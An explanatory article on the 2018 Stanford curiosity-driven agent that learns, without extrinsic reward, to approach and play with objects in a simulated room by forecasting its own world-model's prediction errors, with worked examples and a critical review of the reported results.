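# How curiosity-driven agents learn to approach objects and keep them in view without being rewarded for it

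## What is the experiment, and what does the agent try to maximise?

A curiosity-driven agent is a program that chooses its actions based on how well or badly it predicts its surroundings, rather than on its score in a task. Haber, Mrowca and three colleagues at Stanford University built one and placed it in a simulated room with one or two simple solid shapes. The agent received no reward for finding, approaching or touching a shape. *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (2018) reports that it still learned to search for the shapes, drive up to them and keep them in front of its camera, until it was interacting with an object in about 60% of frames.

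### Reward and curiosity

The experiment uses reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an *agent* learns by trial and error. At every time step, the agent receives an *observation*, here a camera image, and performs an *action*, such as rolling forward or turning left. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations. After an action, the agent receives a number called a *reward*, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

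Normally a person decides what earns a reward. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses a navigation game with nine rooms in which the agent gets +1 for finding a vest and zero otherwise. Even a perfect player needs about 350 steps to reach it from the farthest room. An agent that wanders at random may hardly ever find the vest, and until it does, the learning algorithm has no reward to learn from.

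Researchers call a reward of that sort extrinsic, because it measures success at a task set from outside. An *intrinsic reward* depends only on the agent's own learning or predictions. The simplest way to produce one is to add a *world-model*, a network that learns to predict how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The reward is the size of the world-model's prediction error, so it is large in situations the world-model gets wrong and close to zero in familiar ones. Since the world-model also trains on whatever the agent encounters, the reward for anything learnable shrinks with practice, which gives the agent a reason to move on.

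The 2018 agent's reward is plain prediction error, one of many possible intrinsic rewards. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 of them and sorted them into three families. Curiosity methods reward prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress in an internal model, entropy methods reward visits to rarely seen states, and competency methods reward behaviour whose outcomes the agent can reliably tell apart. Curiosity methods performed best overall. In Craftax, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools, plain prediction error did very well against more elaborate methods, though even the best of the 24 reached only 51% of the score of an agent trained on the game directly.

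### Where the idea came from

Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the two classic versions of curiosity reward, one for prediction error and one for expected improvement, which he dates to 1990 and 1991 (Schmidhuber, 2010). *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes both. Under the reward for error, a controller receives reinforcement whenever the world-model's predictions fail to match reality. As the world-model improves, the controller receives less reinforcement, gets "bored", and turns to parts of the environment that are still unpredictable. Schmidhuber noted that any sensible reinforcement learning algorithm can be used for this.

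Some things never become predictable, and a controller rewarded for prediction error will keep returning to them. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding *learning progress* instead, meaning the fall in prediction error over time. He tested this in a small artificial world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. With the new reward, the error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than with random search.

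In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) write the two rewards in terms of *e*, the world-model's error on an event, and *e′*, its error on the same event after one training update. The reward for error is *e*, and the reward for progress is *e* − *e′*. Suppose an agent nudges a ball, the error is 0.8, and the update reduces it to 0.5. The nudge earns 0.8 under the error reward and 0.3 under the progress reward. Static on a television screen, where the error might be 0.8 both before and after the update, earns 0.8 under the error reward and zero under the progress reward.

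*The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) then used learning progress to guide a real robot, a four-legged toy called the Sony AIBO. The robot was on a baby's playmat with one toy it could bite and one it could bash. It could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch and bite, and five numbers set the details of these movements. It predicted what its sensors would register next and favoured the kinds of action for which its predictions had recently been improving. Over time it moved from things that were easy to learn to harder ones. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) reports that in later runs the robot usually began with disorganised "body babbling", then went through a phase of trying its movements one at a time instead of combining them.

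The researchers had stuck visual tags on the playground's toys, and a ready-made sensor read 1 when a toy was in sight and 0 when it was not. Two more yes-or-no sensors covered biting and swinging objects. The robot therefore did not have to work out from a picture that a toy was in front of it, but it had to discover what it could do with the toy.

Pathak and colleagues did not use ready-made sensors of this kind. Their agents learned from small greyscale screen images in the navigation game and in *Super Mario Bros*. The reward was again prediction error, measured in a learned code for the image instead of in raw pixels. With no other reward, the agent got through a good part of the first level of *Mario*, and in the navigation game it learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls. The agent is rewarded only after it acts, according to how wrong the world-model's prediction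 was, and its policy then shifts a little towards actions that led to such errors.

Haber and colleagues added a second network, the *self-model*, which predicts how large the world-model's error will be over the next several time steps for each action the agent might take. The agent tends to take the action with the highest predicted error. "Self-aware" in the paper's title means only that the agent has a running estimate of where its own predictions will fail.

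The 2018 scheme is less new than it may look. Schmidhuber's 1990 design already had a unit that learned to predict the world-model's error, and a controller whose goal was to drive that unit's activity up. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) named this whole class of designs "error maximization" and described what is, in outline, the 2018 scheme: a learning machine predicts the consequences of actions, a "meta" machine predicts the learning machine's errors, and the robot takes the action with the largest predicted error.

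Haber and colleagues make a narrower claim. To their knowledge, nobody had built an explicitly self-modelling agent that uses intrinsic motivation to learn about its environment and rearrange it. Their agent sees through deep networks that start from random weights, both models learn at the same time, and the surroundings contain solid objects that move when pushed. They contrast this with the "2D game environment" of Pathak and colleagues, a description that fits *Mario* but not the navigation game, which is three-dimensional. The more telling difference is that their agent has loose objects to act on rather than just corridors to move through. A later survey, *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration* (2020), credits the work with much the same advances, namely using curiosity in a physically realistic 3D simulator and a model that learns to anticipate the agent's errors.

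Researchers still use the world-model's error as a reward. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on intrinsic rewards alone. They began with a reward for images that the arm's vision network reconstructed badly. Adding a reward based on the world-model's error reduced the vision network's final reconstruction error by 14.5%.

### The room

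The room is a 10 by 10 metre square built in the game engine Unity, which simulates how things fall, roll and collide according to Newton's laws. It holds one object in the simpler experiments and two in the others. Haber and colleagues drew the objects from a set of 16, made up of spheres, cubes, cones and cylinders in four different proportions each. All have the same blue colour, texture and mass, so they differ only in shape. At the start of a scene, the objects drop to the floor in random places and the agent is given a random position and direction. The scene resets after about 8,000 to 33,000 time steps. Sixteen such rooms run in parallel and supply data to the same two networks.

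The agent's body is a sphere with a camera that faces forward. It can drive forward or backward and turn on the spot, movements called its *ego-motion*. It can also apply a force and a twist to an object, in any direction, if the object is in view and no more than 2 metres away. It does this directly, as it has no arms. NeuroAILab, the Stanford laboratory behind the work, calls the agent a "telekinetic magician baby". A *play state* is any moment when at least one object is in view and within the 2-metre limit.

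An action is therefore a list of numbers. Two set the ego-motion, and six more for each object set the force and twist, so there are eight numbers with one object in the room and fourteen with two. The agent chooses all of these numbers at every step, but those for force and twist have no effect when nothing is within reach.

That makes play rare unless the agent acts to bring it about. From the middle of the room, the agent's 2-metre reach covers about an eighth of the floor, and it can use only the part of that area its camera sees. According to NeuroAILab, an agent acting at random has interesting contact with an object about 1% of the time, and otherwise experiences only its own movement.

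The agent gets no reward for being in a play state or close to a shape, and nobody labels the images to show where a shape is. Its policy tries only to maximise the error of its world-model, whose prediction task is not specific to objects. In the main version of the agent, ID-SP, the world-model does *inverse dynamics prediction*, which means working out which action the agent took from the images before and after it. In a second version, LF-SP, the world-model predicts the next image in a compressed code.

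The design does take objects into account, though. Some of the numbers that make up an action are reserved for objects. Haber and colleagues also had object play in mind when they set the boundary the self-model uses to separate high error from low. They put it above nearly all the errors that come from ego-motion and below nearly all those that come from play. Neither choice rewards the agent for approaching anything, but the second makes it easy for the self-model to distinguish moving from playing.

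### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Both networks make predictions, and both can be wrong. It is easy to lose track of which error the agent is after.

| Quantity | What it measures | What training does to it | What action choice does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model loss | How wrong the world-model is about what happens | Lowers it | Tries to raise it, by way of the forecast |
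| The self-model's forecast | How large the world-model loss will be after a given action | Makes it more accurate | Favours actions for which it is high |
| The self-model's own error | How far the forecast was from the loss that followed | Lowers it | Nothing |

Imagine that the agent has a cone in front of it, one metre away. The self-model forecasts a world-model loss of 0.1 if the agent turns aside and 0.6 if it pushes the cone. The agent will probably push. Say that the world-model then does poorly, with a loss of 0.5. Training now adjusts the world-model so that it would do better on that push, and it adjusts the self-model so that its forecast for such a push moves from 0.6 towards 0.5. (The real self-model sorts losses into coarse classes and gives probabilities for them, but the logic is the same.)

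Haber and colleagues' training objective minimises the world-model's loss and the self-model's error, so neither network is trained to do badly. The agent tries to maximise the world-model's loss only when it chooses its next action. It can raise that loss only by going where the world-model is still weak, and the world-model then trains on the experience the agent collects there.

The agent also has no direct access to the loss it is about to incur, so it acts on the self-model's forecast, which may be poor. Before the self-model has learned anything, the curious agent behaves just like one that acts at random. In a companion paper, *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) say that the world-model loss dips early in training because the agent cannot challenge its world-model effectively until it has learned which actions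 lead to higher loss.

For these reasons, describing the agent as "maximising self-prediction loss" is imprecise. That phrase most naturally means the self-model's own error, which the agent does not seek. Suppose that pushing the cone reliably produces a world-model loss of 0.6 and that the self-model has learned to forecast exactly 0.6. The 2018 agent would keep pushing, because 0.6 is high. An agent that sought self-model error would gain nothing from pushing the cone, since the forecast was right. It would prefer an action whose difficulty it had misjudged, even one much easier than expected.

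The phrase is true only if "self-prediction loss" means the loss that the self-model predicts. The companion paper uses plainer terms, calling the self-model a "loss model" and the maps of its output "loss prediction maps". The main paper calls them "self-prediction maps". Red on these maps marks a movement after which the self-model predicts a high loss for the world-model.

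## How does the agent predict its own errors and choose actions from them?

At every time step, the agent draws 1,000 actions at random, and the self-model predicts the world-model's loss after each one. The agent then chooses one at random, with higher predicted losses making an action more likely to be chosen. It carries out the action and receives a new camera image. The world-model then makes its prediction, and the agent stores the loss along with the image and the action. Both networks train on these stored experiences.

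### Working out the action from the images

Haber and colleagues list the inputs to the inverse dynamics world-model of ID-SP, the main agent, in their companion paper. To work out the action at time *t*, the network receives five consecutive camera images, three up to the moment of the action and two after it. It also receives the actions at times *t* − 2, *t* − 1 and *t* + 1, which helps because an object may still be rolling from an earlier push.

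The world-model predicts the action the agent has just chosen, and it isn't given that action until its prediction is scored. The agent always has a record of the action to use as the correct answer, so nobody needs to label any data.

Each component of an action lies between −1 and 1. Haber and colleagues sort these values into three classes: below −0.1, between −0.1 and 0.1, and above 0.1. For driving, these mean backward, roughly still and forward. The world-model gives a probability for each class and does not have to recover the exact value. Forward speeds of 0.2 and 0.9 belong to the same class, so confusing them does not count as an error.

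The loss for one component is the *cross-entropy*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the world-model gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, an even guess of one third costs 1.10, and a confident mistake that leaves only 0.05 for the correct class costs 3.00. The world-model loss is the average over all components. (The supplement to the main paper calls it an average in one place and a sum in another, but only an average fits the size of the losses it reports.)

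Forces and twists have no effect when no object is within reach, so no network could recover them from the images. The companion paper sets those components to zero before scoring the predictions, so the correct answer for each of them is "middle class".

This greatly affects the size of the loss. A component drawn at random falls in the middle class 10% of the time and in each outer class 45% of the time. A network that predicted from these frequencies alone would have an average loss of about 0.95 per component. With one object in the room, an action has eight components. If nothing is within reach, six of them add no loss, so even a network that hasn't learned to predict ego-motion averages only about 0.24. If the object is within reach, a network that has mastered ego-motion but hasn't learned to predict forces and twists averages about 0.71. Playing with an object can therefore produce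 much more loss than moving around, partly because the world-model has six more components to predict.

### Predicting the next image in a compressed code

Haber and colleagues call predicting what the camera will see next perhaps the most natural task for a world-model. They avoided doing this in pixels because an image contains far more values to predict than an action, which has only eight or fourteen.

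Pathak and colleagues also objected that pixel error may be the wrong thing to be curious about. They imagined an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It could never predict where each leaf will be, so its error would stay high, even though the leaves make no difference to anything it does. They wanted an encoding of the image that keeps only what the agent can control and what can affect it.

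To solve this, they trained an inverse dynamics network and used its internal code. The first part, the *encoder*, turns an image into a list of numbers, the code. The second part works out the action from the codes before and after it. The leaves do not help identify the action, so training does not push the encoder to record them. In their agents, the code had 288 numbers, compared with 7,056 pixel values in the four small greyscale input frames.

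Later evidence supports predicting encoded features instead of raw pixels. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone and compared several ways of encoding the image in eight Atari games and *Super Mario Bros*. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in all nine games, and they suggest that small, irrelevant details may dominate the error. Across 48 Atari games, agents with an inverse dynamics encoder scored higher than random play in 75% of games, and agents with a fixed encoder with random weights did so in 70%. An encoder therefore does not always need much training to be useful.

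The second curious agent of 2018, LF-SP, uses the method of Pathak and colleagues for its world-model. It trains an inverse dynamics network and uses the output of that network's top convolutional layer (the last of its image-processing layers) as the image's code. Another network predicts the next image's code from recent actions and the codes of recent images. Its loss is the squared distance between the predicted code and the actual one. If a code had only two numbers, a prediction of (0.2, 0.5) for an actual code of (0.4, 0.1) would have a loss of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20.

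Of the two curious agents, ID-SP seeks out inverse dynamics errors, while LF-SP uses the inverse dynamics task only to shape the code and seeks out errors in predicting the next code.

LF-SP's encoder learns only from the inverse dynamics task. If it were also trained to make the next code easy to predict, it could succeed by giving every image nearly the same code. Similar precautions are still common. In the robot-arm system of Zarifis and colleagues, the world model's loss does not alter the vision network. *WA-JEPA* (2026), which learns from demonstrated actions, trains its world model on the squared error in predicting encoded future scenes and prevents that loss from changing the target codes.

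Latent prediction has drawbacks too. Burda and colleagues argue that a good code should be compact, contain everything important and stay stable over time. They consider the inverse dynamics code compact, but it changes throughout training and may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. Because the code changes, LF-SP's loss for the same push can rise or fall even when the world-model has learned nothing new about pushing, and the self-model has to keep up with these changes.

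### Forecasting the loss

The self-model is a separate network with its own image encoder. It takes the two most recent camera images and one proposed action, and predicts the world-model's loss at each of the next *T* time steps. Haber and colleagues tried *T* values of 5, 20 and 40.

The self-model does not forecast the loss as an exact number. Haber and colleagues divide losses into classes, and for each future step the self-model gives a probability for every class. Its output is thus a set of *T* probability distributions, written

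p₁(c | images, a), p₂(c | images, a), …, p_T(c | images, a),

where *a* is the proposed action and *c* is a loss class.

A loss's class is the number of thresholds it exceeds. With one object in the room, there is a single threshold, tuned for object attention, so the class is 0 or 1. The threshold is 0.28 for ID-SP and 0.13 for LF-SP, whose loss is on a different scale. With two objects, there are three thresholds, at 0.28, 0.44 and 0.59 for ID-SP and 0.13, 0.26 and 0.59 for LF-SP. In that case, an ID-SP loss of 0.50 is in class 2.

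The one-object agent uses a single threshold, so losses of 0.29 and 2.00 both count as 1. Its self-model learns to predict only whether a step will be hard for the world-model. The agent's aim is therefore narrower than "maximise the world-model's loss" suggests, since it has no reason to prefer a very hard push to one that barely passes the threshold. With three thresholds, the agent has some reason to look for harder situations.

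Haber and colleagues train the self-model by comparing its forecasts with the losses that followed. In an invented example with *T* = 5, the agent considers turning towards an object, and the self-model gives the probabilities of a high loss over the next five steps as 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. The agent then turns, and the losses are 0.12, 0.19, 0.33, 0.41 and 0.25. Losses above a threshold of 0.28 are classed as 1 and the others as 0, so the five classes are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0.

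The self-model's own error is also a cross-entropy, averaged over the five steps. Its first four forecasts gave the higher probability to what actually happened, and their errors were between 0.11 and 0.51. The last forecast gave a 0.7 chance of a high loss that did not occur, for an error of 1.20, which brings the average to 0.51. Training then changes the self-model so that it would give a lower probability to a high loss on the fifth step in similar situations.

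The first of the *T* losses depends mainly on the proposed action, but the later ones also depend on what the agent does next. For example, an agent that turns towards an object may soon be close enough to push it if it keeps driving, but not if it turns away at the next step. The self-model receives the proposed action but not the later ones, so it has to learn how large the loss is on average several steps after an action like this one, given how the agent usually behaves.

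That average changes as the agent learns. Early in training, turning towards an object rarely leads to anything because the agent's next moves are nearly random. Later, the agent tends to approach the object after turning, so the forecast for the same turn should be higher.

Bhaskara and Wang trained a similar network to predict errors, which they call a critic. They argue that its task is easier than the world-model's because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict, not what will happen. They tested it in a small grid world where half of the cells show random noise. The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the correct value by step 400 of 35,000. However, it estimated the error for only a single step, and the amount of noise never changed. The 2018 self-model has to forecast up to 40 steps ahead while both the world-model and the agent's behaviour keep changing.

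### From forecasts to an action

To compare actions, the agent reduces all the forecasts for an action *a* to one score, σ(a). It works out the expected loss class at each future step and adds these up:

σ(a) = Σᵢ Σ_c c · pᵢ(c | images, a),

where *i* runs from 1 to *T*. With only two classes, valued 0 and 1, the expected class at each step is just the probability of a high loss. σ(a) is then the number of the next *T* steps on which the self-model expects the loss to exceed the threshold. If the classes were numbered 1 and 2 instead, every score would rise by *T* and the agent's choices would stay the same.

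In reinforcement learning terms, σ is a kind of *action value*, an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes a certain action and then carries on as usual. Here the reward is the loss class, and the total covers only *T* steps, all weighted equally.

The agent does not simply take the action with the highest score, although a diagram in Haber and colleagues labels this step "argmax", which would mean exactly that. According to the text and the pseudo-code, it draws an action at random with probabilities given by a Boltzmann distribution:

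π(a) ∝ exp(β σ(a)).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The fixed number β controls how strongly the agent favours actions with high scores. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and if it is very large, the agent nearly always takes the highest-scoring action.

Suppose the agent in the invented example can also turn away from the object, and that turning away has a 0.1 probability of a high loss at every step. For now, assume that these are its only two options and that β = 1.

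| Action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | σ | exp(σ) | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn towards the object | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 11.02 | 87% |
| Turn away from it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 13% |

The two actions have the same forecast for step 1, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would have no preference. The forecasts differ only in the later steps, when the agent expects to be able to push the object.

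The choice also depends heavily on β. In this example, the agent would turn towards the object about 55% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.7% of the time with β = 3. Haber and colleagues do not report the value they used.

Because σ is a sum over the *T* steps of the agent's horizon, it can differ much more between actions when *T* = 40 than when *T* = 5. If β stays the same, an agent with a longer horizon will therefore usually choose less randomly as well as look further ahead. An experiment that changes only *T* cannot fully separate these two effects.

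The real agent has far more than two options because its actions are made of continuous numbers, so it cannot score them all. At each step, it samples 1,000 candidate actions, drawing each component uniformly between −1 and 1, then scores them and applies the Boltzmann rule to that set. The self-model combines the action with the image only after encoding the image, so all the candidates can share one encoding, and this should reduce the computation.

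The number of candidates of each kind also affects how often the agent picks that kind. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 candidates turn towards the object and score 2.4 each, while the other 900 score 0.5 each. With β = 1, the agent picks one of the 100 about 43% of the time. Each of them is nearly seven times as likely to be chosen as any one of the other candidates, but there are nine times as many of those.

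Random sampling also covers the possible actions more thinly as objects are added. If we consider only whether each number in an action is positive or negative, there are 256 combinations with one object in the room, so 1,000 candidates average about four per combination. With two objects there are 16,384 combinations, and most have no candidate. A reviewer in the reports published by NIPS (2018) was similarly concerned that an action space that grows with the number of objects may become very hard to handle in cluttered rooms. With ten objects, an action would have 62 numbers.

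The environment assigns each set of six numbers to an object according to the object's position in the agent's view, going from lower left to upper right. After the agent turns, it may push a sphere with the same six numbers it had used to push a cone.

Haber and colleagues explain in the companion paper that they chose this simple rule because they wanted to study the curiosity signal itself, not a sophisticated reinforcement learning algorithm, and because separate forecasts for each future step are easy to draw as maps. They expected the rule to be too simple for longer experiments, such as putting an object on a ramp and then watching it fall.

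The 2018 agent seeks out errors it predicts will be high, but two more recent systems give little or no reward for high errors that were correctly predicted. Bhaskara and Wang subtract the critic's forecast from the world-model's actual error and reward the agent for the difference. Zarifis and colleagues also train a small network to predict the world-model's error, and reward only errors larger than predicted.

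Zarifis and colleagues compared both kinds of reward. The adjusted version produced the 14.5% reduction in reconstruction error mentioned earlier, while adding the raw error produced a reduction of only 6.8%. With the raw error, the robot arm tended to make large, jerky movements, because large movements change the image code more and so cause larger prediction errors. The adjusted reward led to smoother movements. The 2018 agent has no such adjustment, so its self-model will favour any kind of action that reliably produces high loss.

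### Training both networks at once

For each of the 16 parallel rooms, the program keeps a *buffer* of the images, actions and world-model losses from the last 250 time steps. After every three steps in each room, or 48 steps in total, it draws two random examples from each buffer. It uses this *batch* of 32 examples to make one small update to both networks with Adam, a standard method for adjusting network weights, at an initial learning rate of 0.0001. The agent acts and trains at the same time.

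The agent computes each world-model loss as soon as it has the necessary data and stores it in the buffer. The self-model later trains on these stored losses, which may be slightly out of date. With 250 steps in the buffer and three new steps per room for each update, the oldest losses were computed about 83 updates earlier. They also reflect how the agent was behaving at that time, which affects every forecast beyond the first step. A much larger buffer would make both problems worse. Haber and colleagues found that training was stable with buffers of roughly 100 to 1,000 steps.

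The training data also depend on the agent's choices. In ordinary machine learning, a network trains on examples from a fixed source, and its error should fall as it learns. Here, if the self-model starts predicting high losses near objects, the agent goes to objects more often, and object play makes up more of the next training batches. The world-model's average loss can then rise even as it gets better at predicting every kind of event.

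For ID-SP, the training objective has two parts:

minimise L_ID + minimise L_Λ.

L_ID is the world-model's inverse dynamics loss and L_Λ is the self-model's forecasting error. Each loss trains only its own network. LF-SP adds a third loss, for predicting the next code, and its self-model forecasts that loss instead of the inverse dynamics loss.

Unlike the agents of Pathak and colleagues, the 2018 agent has no separate policy network to train. An update that changes the self-model's forecasts also changes the scores of the 1,000 candidates, and so changes the agent's behaviour at the next step.

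## What did the agent learn to do, and how strong is the evidence?

With one object in the room, the curious agent first learned to predict its own movements and then began to seek out the object. With two objects, a version that looked far enough ahead also learned to bring both within reach at once. The evidence is strong for approaching a single object but weaker for gathering two and for some of the gains in learning, partly because the published results do not include repeated training runs.

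### From moving to playing

At first, every agent drives and turns as if at random and rarely comes within reach of the object. As the world-model learns to recognise driving and turning from the camera images, its loss falls. In the curious agent, the loss then rises again, and Haber and colleagues found that this rise coincides with a growing share of frames in a play state.

The agent was now giving the world-model many more pushes to work out, so the rise in loss does not mean that the world-model was getting worse. ID-RP, a control agent with the same world-model, chooses its actions at random. Its loss fell quickly and stayed low because it rarely experienced anything except its own movement.

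The one-object charts cover 200,000 training steps, each of which appears to be one update of the networks. At 48 time steps per update, the agent had taken about 9.6 million time steps by the end.

One NIPS reviewer of the paper by Haber and colleagues called the findings fascinating and particularly liked that the system learns its own motion before getting "bored" and moving on to objects. Another reviewer could not tell how the researchers measured interesting behaviour or determined when a stage begins.

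The published paper measures behavior by the share of frames in a play state and, with two objects, by the average distance between the agent and the objects. Both are averages over the three time steps that each room contributes to an update. Symbols on the curves mark the start of a stage, but the paper gives no rule for placing them, such as a certain rise in loss or share of play. The order of the stages is clear from the curves, but two people could reasonably disagree about when one ends and the next begins.

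### How often each agent played

Haber and colleagues compared the two curious agents with three controls. The random-action control trains its world-model as usual but chooses actions at random instead of using a self-model. The frozen-encoder control, IDRW-SP, uses a self-model to choose actions, but the visual encoder in its world-model keeps its initial random weights. The third control, IDRW-RP, combines a frozen encoder with random actions.

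| Agent | World-model's visual encoder | Choice of actions | Frames in a play state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious agent (ID-SP) | Learns | Self-model | 61.1% |
| Frozen-encoder control (IDRW-SP) | Stays random | Self-model | 47.9% |
| Latent-prediction agent (LF-SP) | Learns | Self-model | 12.8% |
| Frozen encoder and random actions (IDRW-RP) | Stays random | Random | 0.50% |
| Random-action control (ID-RP) | Learns | Random | 0.40% |

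The curious agent played about 150 times as often as the random-action control, or about 60 times as often using NeuroAILab's rounder figure of about 1% for random action. A gap this large is unlikely to have come from one lucky training run.

The companion paper also supports the result. In it, Haber and colleagues report that a curious agent with a horizon of 40 steps played in 59.0% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent acting at random. The one-object agents in the main paper seem to have used a horizon of only 5 steps, so learning to approach one object doesn't appear to require a long horizon.

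The two controls that act at random give a rough idea of the noise. They should spend the same share of time in play states, since neither uses what it has learned to choose its actions, but one spent 0.40% and the other 0.50%. In the companion paper, the equivalent of the 0.50% agent spent 0.2%. When play is this rare, even a twofold difference between agents is weak evidence that they behave differently.

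Surprisingly, the frozen-encoder control played more than three-quarters as much as the curious agent and nearly four times as much as the latent-prediction agent. The published paper's summary, that object interaction increases "much less or not at all" in the controls, understates how much this control played. The result suggests that the self-model can draw the agent to objects even when the world-model has not learned good visual features.

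The latent-prediction agent also acts through a self-model, but it played only a fifth as much as the curious agent. Play evidently depends heavily on what the world-model has to predict. Seeking prediction error is not enough by itself to ensure play, even in a room that contains almost nothing besides the objects.

The paper describes this measure inconsistently. The results table calls it "object frequency", and the chart captions describe it as the percentage of frames in which an object is "present", which would normally mean in view. The text, however, describes it as the frequency of play states. The result for random action, one frame in 250, only makes sense if the text is right, because a camera turning around in a room with one object would have it in view far more often.

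The share of play also combines two skills, finding the object and staying with it. In an average scene of about 20,000 time steps, an agent could reach 61% by searching for nearly 8,000 steps and then never losing the object. It could also reach 61% by finding the object almost immediately, then losing it and finding it again hundreds of times. The time to first contact and the length of each contact would tell these cases apart, but the paper's measures include neither. The evidence that the agent searches efficiently comes mainly from the self-prediction maps.

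### Gathering two objects

With two objects in the room, the curious agent with *T* = 40 went through a further stage. On their poster, Haber and colleagues call the four stages ego-motion learning, emergence of object attention, one-object learning and two-object learning. In the last stage, the world-model loss rose again, and the agent spent more time with both objects in play and stayed closer to them. Its average distance from the objects fell to about 2 metres, the limit of its reach. Two random points in a room of this size are about 5.2 metres apart on average, so the agent must often have had both objects close by.

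The poster shows the first 80,000 training steps in detail, then its time axis jumps to 320,000, 560,000 and 800,000. The longest two-object run shown was therefore four times as long as the one-object runs. Like the paper, the poster marks the boundaries between stages with symbols and doesn't give exact times.

Haber and colleagues say the agent has learned to take advantage of the greater difficulty, and therefore "interestingness", of having two objects together. Some of this greater difficulty comes from how the loss is calculated, since the force and twist components for an object out of reach add almost nothing to the loss.

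If a world-model has mastered ego-motion but not forces and twists, each component it cannot work out costs about 0.95, as in the one-object case. Averaged over the 14 components of an action, its loss is then

- 6 × 0.95 / 14 ≈ 0.41 with one object within reach
- 12 × 0.95 / 14 ≈ 0.81 with both objects within reach

Bringing the second object within reach doubles the loss, even if the objects never touch. Collisions may make prediction harder still, but the agent would have a reason to gather the objects even if none occurred.

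This extra stage did not appear with shorter horizons. The main paper reports that it was absent at *T* = 5, and the companion paper reports that an agent with *T* = 20 learned to play with one object but not with both at once. The latent-prediction agent did not reach this stage even with *T* = 40. These agents had both objects in play only slightly more often than an agent acting at random.

Gathering objects may take foresight, because bringing a second object into range can take many steps, and a self-model that forecasts only five cannot link the first step to the result. But a longer horizon also makes the agent's choices less random if β stays the same. Testing an agent with *T* = 20 and twice the β would help to separate the two explanations. If it gathered both objects, the agents with shorter horizons may have failed partly because they acted too randomly.

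Haber and colleagues also give fewer numbers for the two-object result. They say they "robustly" observe the extra stage at *T* = 40, but they do not say in how many training runs. They plot the share of two-object play as a curve but leave it out of the results table.

A NIPS reviewer of Haber and colleagues' paper pointed out that the agent was tested with at most two objects and asked how its behaviour would develop in rooms with more. The published paper still includes no tests with more than two. Finding one object and keeping it in view could be enough in a nearly empty room, but in a crowded one the agent would also have to choose between objects.

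### What the agent learned from playing

The reviewers also found the results table unclear. One was unsure exactly how its comparisons worked, and another asked what data the accuracies came from. The published paper explains this in reasonable detail.

To test the world-models, Haber and colleagues collected two sets of 4,800 examples from agents acting at random. In the "hard" set, an object is in a play state just before the action that the world-model has to infer. The "easy" set contains only ego-motion. Using random actions makes the comparison fairer to the random-action control, because the curious agent is not tested on the kind of pushes it prefers to make.

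Haber and colleagues also tested whether the networks had learned information about objects that they were never trained to report. They kept each network fixed and fitted simple linear models to its internal features. One model predicted whether an object was in view, another predicted where its centre was in the image, and a third predicted which of the 16 shapes it was. They trained each linear model on 16,000 examples and tested it on 8,000 others.

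| Test | Random-action control | Curious agent | Latent-prediction agent | Frozen-encoder control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, easy set | 96.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 56.0% |
| Driving, hard set | 90.4% | 95.9% | 95.4% | 69.2% |
| Force, hard set | 42.1% | 51.1% | 45.1% | 33.1% |
| Twist, hard set | 41.3% | 43.2% | 43.2% | 32.1% |
| Error in detecting an object | 0.92% | 0.92% | 0.60% | 3.0% |
| Error in locating an object | 5.94 pixels | 4.36 pixels | 5.94 pixels | 10.14 pixels |
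| Shape recognition, trained with one object | 12.3% | 28.5% | 18.7% | 22.0% |
| Shape recognition, trained with two objects | 16.1% | 39.7% | 21.1% | not reported |

The curious agent scored 51.1% at predicting forces on the hard set, compared with 42.1% for the random-action control. With 4,800 examples in the test set, chance variation in those examples is unlikely to explain the nine-point gap. The gap for twists was only 1.9 points, small enough that another training run might remove it. The companion paper combines forces and twists into one score, on which the curious agent with *T* = 40 got 44.4% and the control got 39.8%.

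Even the best of these scores may be less impressive than it looks, because the paper does not say whether it scores each component separately or counts an answer only when all three components are right. If it scores them separately, a program that always answered "above 0.1" would get 45% without looking at the images, because 45% of randomly chosen values fall in that class. The curious agent would then be only six points better than that program at predicting forces, and slightly worse at predicting twists. If all three components must be right, the same program would score about 9%, and 51.1% would be a very good result. No network could reach 100% under either method, because some pushes, such as pressing a resting object into the floor, have no visible effect.

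The curious agent could still recognise its own movement after spending most of its later training with an object. On the easy set, it identified driving 95.3% of the time, almost as often as the random-action control. It was better than the control at recognising its own driving when an object was within reach, a situation the control had rarely experienced.

The frozen-encoder control also had plenty of experience with objects, but it was much worse at predicting forces and twists than even the random-action control. Play supplied useful data, but the world-model also had to be able to learn from it.

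The biggest gains were in recognising shapes. Chance is 6.25% with 16 shapes, and the fairest comparison is between agents that trained under the same conditions:

- With one object, the curious agent scored 28.5% and the random-action control 12.3%.
- With two objects, the curious agent scored 39.7% and the random-action control 16.1%.

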